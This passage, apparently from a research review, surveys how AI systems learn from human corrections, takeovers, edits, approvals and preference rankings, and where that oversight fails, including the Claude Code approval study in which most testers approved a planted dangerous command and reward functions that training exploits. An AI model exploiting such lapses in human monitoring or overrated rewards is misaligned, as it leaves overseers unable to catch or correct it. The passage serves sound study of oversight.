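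### Why more accurate labels made things worse

With the lenient teacher, reviewing the mismatches made the results worse in both games, even though it removes false alarms. In Flappy Bird, the agent did worse than one that never asked for help.

In Catcher, a demonstrator moves away from a bad fruit while it is still far off, whereas the agent would have moved towards it. If the agent keeps this raw mismatch, it later asks for help at that distance, and the teacher tells it to move away. But if the teacher reviews the mismatch, she correctly says that one step towards a distant fruit is acceptable, so the agent takes the step without asking. After a few more steps, it is close to the fruit, where the demonstrator never went. It has no labels there, so it still doesn't ask for help.

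Each verdict was correct for a single action, but the danger came from a series of actions. The false alarms had served as an early warning. In Flappy Bird, the reviewed labels marked the start of the approach to a copper pipe as safe, and the agent flew high without asking. This explains why the review didn't help, but not why the agent scored lower than one that never asked.

The raw mismatches also show that a better detection score does not always mean better behaviour. In Catcher with the lenient teacher, the mismatches led to a much lower F1 score than corrections but a higher reward, because the agent asked for help more often than it needed to.

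An experiment with less skilful demonstrators, who chose at random among acceptable actions, gave the opposite result. With 50,000 labels in Catcher, the combined labels were 48% accurate when the demonstrator was perfect and 93% accurate when it was imperfect. A perfect demonstrator never disagreed with the agent on the left-hand side of the screen, where all fruit is good, so the algorithm treated every observation with any mismatch as suspect. When the demonstrator was less predictable, mismatches occurred everywhere but more often in blind spots, which was a better clue. Yet the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were and the agent asked roughly half as often. Using a third of the labels from a perfect demonstrator to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest from an imperfect one, recovered much of the lost reward.

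### Reaching the states the teacher prevents

In Catcher, the agent scored lower with corrections than with raw mismatches because the teacher always steered it away before it got close to a bad fruit. The log therefore had no bad labels for the closest, most dangerous positions. It could even have good labels for them, since the agent was allowed to sit directly under good fruit, which looks the same to it as bad fruit. When a game began with the paddle already near a bad fruit, the agent had no bad labels that would lead it to ask for help.

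To confirm this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent act without interruption while the teacher only recorded verdicts. The resulting map was much better. DAgger collects labels in a similar way, which is harmless in a game where the program puts a kart back after it falls off the track, but with a real car would mean letting the crash happen.

Their safer remedy extends the teacher's "unacceptable" label to the observations that would have followed. The system uses the corrections data to learn a dynamics model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Suppose the teacher stops the paddle three positions away from a bad fruit. The model predicts that the agent would next have been two positions away, then one, then directly underneath, so the system marks those observations as unacceptable too. In Catcher, this brought the reward close to that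 of the uninterrupted agent without the dangerous runs, and it also helped in Flappy Bird. The method can mark some safe observations by mistake, which leads to extra questions. It also assumes that the dynamics are predictable a few steps ahead, and falling fruit is easier to predict than traffic.

The other remedy adds corrections to demonstrations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept a fixed set of demonstration labels, 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, and added growing numbers of labels from corrections. This considerably improved the F1 score on seen observations in Catcher and raised the reward in both games. In the Catcher test of reward, the "bad" verdicts from the added corrections were also passed forward. Because the comparison was with demonstrations alone, it shows that corrections fill gaps in demonstrations, but not whether the demonstrations added anything to the corrections.

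All of this evidence comes from two small games with a handful of variables each, and no human took part. The simulated teacher always saw the true state and reacted at once. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work and expect people to add other kinds of noise, such as delay. The exact scores are therefore of little use for predicting results with cars or robots. Corrections should still miss the worst states there, because any teacher who prevents an accident also prevents the agent from recording it.

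Reviewing a recording avoids this problem because the run has already finished. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, showed labelers short segments of an agent's behaviour. A labeler could pick a state and give a better action, or give no feedback if everything looked good. This takes little effort, and at most 1% of the agent's steps were labeled. But the paper's simulated labelers normally corrected only the step that fell furthest short of the labeler's own choice, so any other mistakes in the segment went unmarked.

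To fill such gaps, the agent also learned from a proxy reward, a rough formula for the task. Jiang and colleagues expected the formula and the labeler to be wrong in different states, so that each could compensate for the other. In a small study, real people gave 500 labels per task. One task was a simulated highway game, where the formula penalised only crashes. A car trained on both the labels and the formula crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for a policy cloned from the labels alone. The car learned to overtake at speed from the labels, which it never did from the formula alone, and the formula helped it avoid some of the crashes that the few labels didn't prevent.

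### Pushes on a robot arm

A person standing next to a robot can also correct it by pushing its arm. The robot then has to work out what the push was for. A common approach scores each path by a weighted sum of a few features, such as the arm's height above the table or the tilt of the cup it carries. After a push, the robot compares the features of the new path with those of the original and adjusts the weights in proportion to the differences.

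This can teach it things the person never meant. Suppose she pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, and the cup tips a little. Both features have changed, so the robot also learns that tilting is good. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) calls these unintended corrections. It proposes that the robot assume the person means to change only one feature at a time, work out which one, and adjust only that feature's weight. She can still change another feature a moment later. However, if she means to lower the arm and level the cup with a single push, the robot learns only one of the two corrections.

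A single push can mislead the robot even when the person makes it exactly as intended. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a two-armed robot carries a bag past some obstacles, and the person wants the bag neither squeezed nor stretched. She has to move one arm at a time, and moving the first arm away from an obstacle brings it closer to the second arm. A robot that interprets this push by itself learns that she wants the bag squeezed, although her next push would move the second arm and restore the distance. The paper's robot therefore interprets the pushes as a sequence, which shows that she wants to keep the distance between the arms the same.

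Neither remedy helps if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose she steers the arm around a laptop, but the robot represents only height and tilt. The log records the push, but the robot can only interpret it as a preference about height or tilt, or ignore it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested this with a real arm and a simulated person on three tasks: staying close to a table, not passing above a laptop, and keeping a cup upright. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. When one or more features were missing, the paper's method beat both alternatives, including one that also received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. So learning can work around a missing feature to some extent, at least in tasks as simple as these.

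### Edits to generated text

People who use a language model to draft emails, code or medical notes correct it every day by editing its drafts before using them. These edits cost the developer nothing, show exactly which words changed, and come from someone who wants a good result. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that each edit can serve as three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate, the pair of texts shows a preference for the edited one, and the amount of editing measures how bad the draft was. By this last measure, an unedited draft looks perfect.

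But people often fix one or two things and leave the rest. To measure how much this matters, Misra and colleagues had a language model play two types of user. Both had the same hidden list of wishes for a piece of writing, for example that it should be brief and in the second person. The strong user edited the draft to satisfy the whole list, while the weak user edited for only some of the wishes each time. They trained a drafting model on each user's edits, then measured how much a strong user still had to change, relative to the length of the draft.

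For article summaries, the untrained model scored about 0.95, meaning the strong user changed nearly as many words as the draft contained. Training the model to imitate the strong user's edited texts reduced this to 0.54, while imitating the weak user's reduced it only to 0.93, although results varied a lot between training runs. With the weak user's edits, the model was learning from texts with two problems fixed and three remaining as if they were good writing. Training on the pairs as preferences gave 0.83 with the weak user's edits but 1.08 with the strong user's, worse than no training. Combining the two methods worked best, giving 0.21 with strong edits and 0.36 with weak ones. The gap between the two users was much smaller for emails, so partial edits don't always do this much damage.

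The paper's theory explains why repeated editing can still work. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft into the ideal reply. If users also tend to edit towards better replies, one round of edits shrinks the gap between the model's replies and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ times its former size. With γ = 0.1, a model that imitates the edited replies perfectly might close only a tenth of the gap. If the developers then deploy the new model, collect fresh edits and train again, as in DAgger, about 22 rounds are enough to close nine-tenths of the gap. The guarantee requires γ to be above zero for every request. For a fault that no user notices, such as a plausible but false date, the chance of an ideal edit is zero, and no number of rounds is guaranteed to fix it.

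Edits can also contain information the model couldn't have known. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied a product that listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinician's notes. In a sample of 30,000 appointments, they estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a clinician might add a recent lab result that nobody mentioned aloud. If developers train the model to produce the edited note from the original input, they teach it to write lab results it has never seen. The contractor who writes down a museum's opening date creates the same problem, except that no prior knowledge could give the model a patient's lab result.

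Real edited notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a public test from hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of patients' stays, and a larger model edited the drafts to match what clinicians had actually written. Training on these edits made the summaries closer to the clinicians' versions but less faithful to the records the models had been given. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for one model, from 2.92 to 1.95 for another, and from 2.32 to 2.14 for the third. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and, for eight of them, judged the summary from the model not trained on the edits to be better grounded in the records.

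The remedy was to split each edited summary into separate changes, undo those that the records didn't support, and train on what remained. This kept much of the improvement and largely removed the harm. Nurse practitioners judged the resulting summaries at least as well grounded as the untrained model's in nine cases out of ten. A language model decides which changes have support, and for one of the drafting models its judgments matched clinicians' 78% of the time. The edits were simulated, and some only looked unsupported because the public records are incomplete, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain.

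Discarding the unsupported edits makes sense for training, but they are worth keeping as a record of failures, because each one can mark something the clinician knew and the system could not have found out. If many of them add lab results, the developers should connect the system to the laboratory's records.

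## Interventions depend on the person noticing in time

Someone supervising a running robot has to spot a problem and act in time, whereas a clinician can correct a draft note an hour after the model wrote it.

Suppose a robot picks up a tray of glasses slightly off centre. As it crosses the kitchen, the glasses begin to slide, and the person watching takes control and levels the tray. The log records the time and state at which she judged that things had gone too far, and the actions she then took. But it doesn't identify the grip as the cause, because she stepped in ten seconds later. One training method, RLIF, gives a negative reward when a takeover begins (*UniIntervene++*, 2026). The algorithm must then learn, over many runs, which earlier actions tend to lead to takeovers.

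### How likely an error is to bring a stop

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, propose a formula for when a person stops a run. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the system can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. The error Δ is the *Q* of the best available action minus the *Q* of the action the system took, so the best action has an error of 0. If nobody has stopped the run before step τ, the chance of a stop at that step is

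1 − exp(−λ × (Δ(τ) + ρΔ(τ − 1) + ρ²Δ(τ − 2) + …))

Here λ sets how unforgiving the person is, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much earlier errors still count.

With λ = 0.5, a single error of size 2 causes an immediate stop with probability 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63. For an error of size 0.1, the probability is 0.05. The stop can also come later, while the error still counts. If ρ = 0.5 and the system makes no further errors, the total probability of a stop, immediate or later, is 0.86 for the large error and 0.10 for the small one.

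Small errors can add up. A system that makes an error of 0.1 at every step has a 59% chance of being stopped within ten steps. But the step where the person stops it is no worse than the others, and the stop alone doesn't show whether one large error or several small ones caused it.

A run that ends without a stop is censored, meaning we know that no stop came before the end, but not whether one would have come a moment later. Suppose half of all runs are faultless and half contain one error, made early enough for the person to react. The absence of a stop lowers the probability that a run contained an error from 50% to 12% if such errors are large, but only to 47.5% if they are small.

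These figures assume she watches every run. If she watches only half of them, silence lowers the probability of a large error to 36%. The formula has no separate term for attention, although a smaller λ could represent a person who is less alert on average. Baur and colleagues tested the formula only with simulated stops.

### Failures that bring no stop

People may put up with a small error every time it happens, even though the formula implies that they will eventually stop the system if the error recurs in enough runs. If a robot always sets cups down a little too hard, its owner may never think it worth pressing a button.

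A run can end before the person notices a failure that builds up slowly. Suppose a system makes an error of 0.02 at every step, so that after 100 steps the total is 2, as large as the single error in the earlier example. The chance that the person stops the system at some point in those 100 steps is 86%. But if each run lasts only ten steps, 84% of runs end without an intervention.

Sudden failures leave no time to react. A gripper can crush an egg before anyone reaches the controls, leaving nothing to take over. If the failure is also irreversible, a stop can record it but not prevent it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, notes that control may return to users only after consequential actions have begun or finished. It also covers failures in which the person recognises the problem and tries to stop the system but can't.

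Other failures are invisible while the system runs. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. They ran a security scanner on the code before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Yet users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both kinds of session. A vulnerability usually doesn't stop the program from working, so the developer has no reason to interrupt.

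### What silence means

A person may also stay silent because she approves, isn't looking, or prefers to wait. Waiting is common in Baumann and colleagues' data, where users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Counting every uninterrupted turn as approved would therefore be wrong nearly half the time. The median turn lasts only about 20 seconds, so it is often easier to let the agent finish, which explains part of the gap. The users were developers who had chosen to share their sessions, and others may behave differently.

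Many people never object when a model fails. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. Most conversations in the sample consisted of a single question and answer, so the user would have had to write again just to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the questions to newer models, the failure rate dropped substantially, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

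Ramakrishnan and colleagues' training method counted silence as approval, but not every method does. *Learning from Interventions* (2020), by Spencer and colleagues, used takeovers to constrain the robot's estimates of how good its actions are, and their follow-up paper covers both explicit and implicit feedback. According to *Training in Deployment* (2026), a more recent method, MILE, models the person's decision to intervene and learns from both interventions and their absence. MILE uses silence more carefully, but it works only as well as its model of the person.

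### What makes people take over a robot

Researchers often test such methods on simulated people, so it matters when real people step in. *Q-OIL* examined this with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 training runs. The researchers used a separately trained policy to estimate how good each action and state was. When people took over, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or reversed.

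Baur and colleagues' formula partly allows for this because it adds up past errors, but a simulated person who reacts only to the current action does not. *Q-OIL* used a simulated person who responds to stalled progress, and six training methods ranked in the same order with it as with real people. However, the simulation was tuned on data from real people, and six methods is a small number to compare.

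People who intervene only when a robot stops making progress may miss harm it does while it is still progressing. For example, a robot that scratches a table while wiping it quickly never appears stuck.

In the same study, people's actions were also worse during takeovers than in their demonstrations. Some of the difference may come from strategy. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. *Q-OIL*'s method therefore adds a bonus for people's actions during takeovers but still lets the robot learn better ones from the task's reward. The bonus must apply only to the person's actions. If it spread back to earlier steps, as rewards normally do in reinforcement learning, the robot would also learn to get into trouble that makes people take over. The method achieved 10–50% higher success than competing ones, in simulation and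 on real robots.

Other recent systems make similar allowances. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad data because controlling a humanoid remotely is hard. It cites an earlier finding that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot's hand jump and perform worse afterwards. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used takeovers to train a policy shared across a fleet of robots, in a project with 96 of them. The system stored successful runs in full and marked who was in control in each frame, but trained only on the operators' actions, leaving out hesitant or abrupt movements around the change of control. Storing whole runs lets engineers look back for the bad grip that led to the sliding glasses. But a log of successful runs leaves out any takeover that came too late to save the task.

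### Letting the person or the robot decide

In all of these examples, the person decides when to take over, which researchers call human gating. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a change to DAgger, which can be awkward for a human driver. When the learner is in control and the car doesn't respond to her steering, she can't judge how well she is steering, and her labels may get worse. HG-DAgger let her take full control whenever she thought the car was in danger and keep it until she handed it back. The learner was trained only on her actions during those stretches, so it got no labels from the times when she didn't intervene.

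They tested this on a car weaving between parked vehicles. In simulation, the car's rate of crashing or leaving the road fell faster and more steadily than with DAgger or behaviour cloning. The last round of training produced fewer labels than planned because the car had become good enough to avoid danger without help. According to a footnote, the method doesn't suit situations in which the person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

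Human gating also requires constant monitoring, which is impractical if one person supervises many robots. In robot gating, the robot asks for help instead. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases the request on estimates of novelty and risk. To estimate novelty, it trains several policies on different samples of the data and measures how much their chosen actions disagree, since disagreement suggests an unfamiliar state. Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability of completing the task, with later success counting for less. Including risk lets the robot ask for help with familiar but delicate steps, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf.

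The supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask for help, for example at about 1% of steps. The system then sets its thresholds so that only the top 1% of novelty or risk scores among the states it has visited would trigger a request. In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. With this system, the robots performed 80% better and the people did 58% better on their own task than with the next best algorithm.

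But a robot can't ask for help with a problem it doesn't represent. The car from the earlier example represents an ambulance as a white van, so its policies would all drive on, and its risk estimate would be as low as for any other van. A safety driver might hear the siren, so each kind of gating can catch problems the other misses. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning system decides when to intervene, what to do and when to give control back, but a person can still take over.

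Another approach gives people more time by showing them what the machine is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the person sees a simulated car's predicted path as a line of dots and intervenes if it leads to a collision. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses an augmented-reality display to show a real robot's planned motion in its workspace. When someone takes over, the system stores the robot's abandoned plan next to what the person did from the same position. The record then shows what the robot was about to do, which is part of what an ordinary takeover cuts off. But a preview of the motion won't show problems such as a cup being too slippery to hold.

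### What self-driving reports count

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each time a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or other concern. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The reports leave out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. They also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit rather than a testing permit, so a company's record can end just as its cars begin to carry the public.

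The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people use them to score safety. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The software may have got worse, but the figure would also fall if Nuro moved its tests to harder roads or told its drivers to be more cautious. A company whose drivers react too late, or don't notice a problem at all, reports fewer disengagements.

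In April 2026, California adopted rules that replace these reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old requirement covered precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Takeovers will now count only when the driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other measures, including hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Police can also now issue notices for traffic violations.

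Recording hard braking is a useful addition because a car's sensors can do it whether or not anyone notices a problem. But a car that drives on past an ambulance doesn't brake hard or get stuck, and a takeover might not count either, since nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense. Unless the car causes a collision, the authorities may learn of the failure only if a police officer sees it.

### Approvals that people give without looking

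A system can remove the ambiguity of silence by asking for permission before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But when the agent presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them.

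To test whether people were reading the requests, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people and doesn't track any one person's attention over time.

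The testers worked in a prepared environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing the requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six of the commands it missed, and the other 110 got past both.

In these conditions, a logged "yes" was hardly better evidence of approval than silence. Wanting to review carefully may not be enough either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

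Interruptions are ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But at least 19% did not necessarily involve a failure, because the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. A developer who treated every interruption as a failure would train the agent to avoid some good work.

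Coding agents can also stop and ask, as in robot gating. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in the sessions they studied, where it asked in only about 3% of turns. The two studies covered different users and tasks, so both results may be right. Neither study shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

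### Whether experience helps

Claude Code users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The more experienced users also let the agent act without any approval in a larger share of sessions, over 40% compared with roughly 20%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so have less to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

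Within Anthropic, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. But the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled in the same period, so it may have needed less help.

There is more support for the idea that experienced people notice more. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a model to rate how skilfully users worked with ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. The rating method explains some of this difference, because the model judged fluency partly by whether users refined and questioned the answers. Anthropic avoids that problem by measuring experience as the number of sessions, but its data doesn't show which failures the interruptions caught.

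The most fluent users also attempted harder tasks and met failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. Multiplying each group's failure rate by the share of its failures that were invisible shows that even the most fluent users, who objected most often, let a failure pass without comment in about 14% of their conversations. For the least fluent users, the figure was about 21%.

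## Preference rankings record which output is better, not whether either is acceptable

Requiring raters to choose between two outputs avoids the ambiguity of a missing response, but their choice is recorded the same way whether both outputs are good or both are bad.

### Scores that measure only differences

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every output a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

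P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers fit the reward function in RLHF by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a patient on blood thinners asks a chatbot what to take for back pain. Two answers recommend ibuprofen, and neither warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Ignoring the omission, a doctor would give the clearer answer 2 points and the other 1. If the missing warning lowers each score by 6 points, the scores become −4 and −5. The difference is still 1, so doctors prefer the clearer answer 73% of the time, as they would if both answers were safe. More comparisons of the same two answers would not reveal the omission. If a third answer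 included the warning and scored 1, doctors would prefer it to the clearer of the first two 99% of the time. The comparisons therefore reveal the fault only if some answer avoids it.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out the same cancellation in training. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ between prompts. The scores therefore don't show whether a model handles questions about medicines worse than questions about recipes. Comparing answers to different prompts would help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons significantly improve the learned reward function, especially when the answers to each prompt are too alike, which is probably common. But they still don't show how high an answer must score to be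 acceptable.

In some fields, both answers may fail in most pairs. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to 2, with negative scores indicating clinically meaningful failures. On questions about ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% of answers from older models such as GPT-4o failed on at least one of the two criteria. If failures were independent, both answers would fail in 81% of pairs and exactly one in 18%. In endocrinology, only 0.5% of answers failed, yet a ranking of models would look much the same in either specialty.

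Models from the same family probably share even more faults, yet votes between them can be surprisingly one-sided. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Based on the models' overall scores, yi-large-preview should have beaten its sibling yi-large 55% of the time, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Perhaps a small difference is easier to judge when the answers are otherwise alike. A lopsided result is therefore weak evidence that the winner is much better, let alone that it is good.

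### One choice for several qualities

Suppose one answer about back pain includes the warning but is curt, while the other leaves it out but is clear and well organised. A rater who gives 1 point for the warning and 1.5 for presentation will prefer the dangerous answer 62% of the time. Developers can estimate these weights from enough comparisons in which the two qualities vary separately. But the weight raters gave the warning may be too low for safety.

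The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study seldom chose an answer they considered more dangerous. In 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the chosen answer had the lower harmlessness score in only 4.0% of cases and the lower accuracy score in 2.1%. But it scored no higher than the rejected answer on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases and on accuracy in 39.0%, usually because the two scores were equal. In those cases, the choice gives no positive evidence about that criterion.

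Length, clarity and completeness also predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features, but that label may not fit completeness, since a complete medical answer includes the necessary warnings. The two groups overlap a lot in what they predict. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the overall scores people gave much less than refusals did.

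A choice also doesn't record how much the difference between two outputs matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same large difference in score. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model people would most prefer. In their example, one model wins two of three prompts through better style, worth 0.2 each time, and the other wins the third by correcting a medical error, which is worth 100.

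Preference rankings also omit the rater's confidence. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced choice leaves the same record whether the rater was torn or sure.

### Why rare failures almost never appear

Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer in every 100,000, at random. A comparison can expose the failure only if exactly one of the two answers is dangerous. The probability of that is 2 × 0.00001 × 0.99999, or about 1 in 50,000, so 10,000 comparisons contain an average of 0.2 such pairs and have an 82% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of at least one, developers would need about 150,000 comparisons. If the model answered ten million questions a day, it would give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

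Failures often cluster on particular prompts, which makes the problem worse. The same overall failure rate could come from one kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 90,000 prompts and gets a dangerous answer nine times out of ten. Both answers to such a prompt usually fail, and only 18% of pairs contain exactly one failure. The expected number of such pairs in 10,000 comparisons then falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

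### The answers that nobody compared

Comparisons are informative mainly about the kinds of answers that appear in them, which in InstructGPT's case came mostly from before reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues analyse this using the ratio π(*y*|*x*)/μ(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and μ(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model that wrote the answers being compared. Theorists also call a limit on this ratio "coverage", but it concerns single answers, not failure regions.

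Suppose training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase. If the learned reward function overrates this answer by 10 points, the mistake adds 10² × 0.000001, or 0.0001, to the average squared error on the original model's answers, but adds 1 on the trained model's answers. A check on held-out comparisons would probably miss the mistake, yet reinforcement learning favours exactly the answers that the reward function overrates.

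Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains a model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly if the comparisons leave out some possible answers. For example, if there are three possible answers but the comparisons include only the first two, the ideal model might give those two 60% and 40% of the time. A model that gives them 59.4% and 39.6% of the time fits the data equally well, because the ratio is the same. It gives the third answer the remaining 1% of the time, and the data contain no evidence about whether that answer is harmless.

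RLHF needs a weaker condition because it samples answers from the model during training and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If the starting model never gives the third answer, the penalty prevents the trained model from giving it. But real language models give almost any answer a small probability, and Song and colleagues note that a model can drift only a little on average and still make a particular answer vastly more common.

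Later work calculates how this affects the number of comparisons needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a coverage coefficient for pairs of answers, and its guarantee for a fixed dataset requires a number of comparisons proportional to that coefficient. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed dataset with one that developers refresh from the current model after each round of training. To reach an error of ε, the fixed dataset can need on the order of *C*/ε² comparisons, where *C* measures how poorly the initial answers cover the ideal model's. With fresh batches, the number is on the order of *C* × log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 × *C* comparisons for the fixed dataset and about 4.6 × *C* with fresh batches. The proof covers a simplified class of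 models and assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

Fresh comparisons take more work because somebody has to keep judging. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), developers can instead generate one batch from the current model and mix it with existing data. The mixture may also help expose faults that the current model's answers share. If the model always leaves out the bleeding warning, any two of its answers will lack it, but an answer from another model might include it.

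### Pooling raters who know different things

Suppose a hundred people compare two answers about treating a cold. Ninety-five find the second slightly more helpful. The other five know that the decongestant it recommends can be dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If everyone votes for the answer they think is better, the second wins 95 to 5, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a lead of 2.9 points. But if the ninety-five each think it is 0.1 points better and the five each think it is 10 points worse, then on average the group judges it 0.4 points worse. When each pair of answers has only one rater, as is typical, the dissenting votes look like random mistakes.

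*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this problem hidden context: raters use information that the reward function doesn't receive. The problem also arises when raters hold different values. The paper proposes learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the raters disagree, and developers can then train the model to avoid answers that might score very badly. This works only if some of the raters know about the danger.

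### What ratings add, and how unreliable they are

If raters scored each answer separately, a doctor could give both ibuprofen answers 1 out of 7, and the low scores would reflect the shared omission. Ratings can also be cheaper than comparisons, but *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings are inefficient for ordering items of similar quality.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 means no agreement among the judges' rankings and 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons gave no common scale, so Zhao and colleagues set one using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Agreement about beauty may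 not carry over to judgments about factual errors.

Ratings and rankings of text often give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both from people for 500 pairs of answers, and the results matched in only 40.6% of pairs. Many of the mismatches were mild, with a tie under one method and a winner under the other. But the two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs and the same winner in 27.3%, so when both gave a winner, they conflicted about a third of the time. In one case, people comparing the answers preferred a dense one to a dull one, while people rating them marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. Some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, since one person's ranking matched the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting some ties as half a match.

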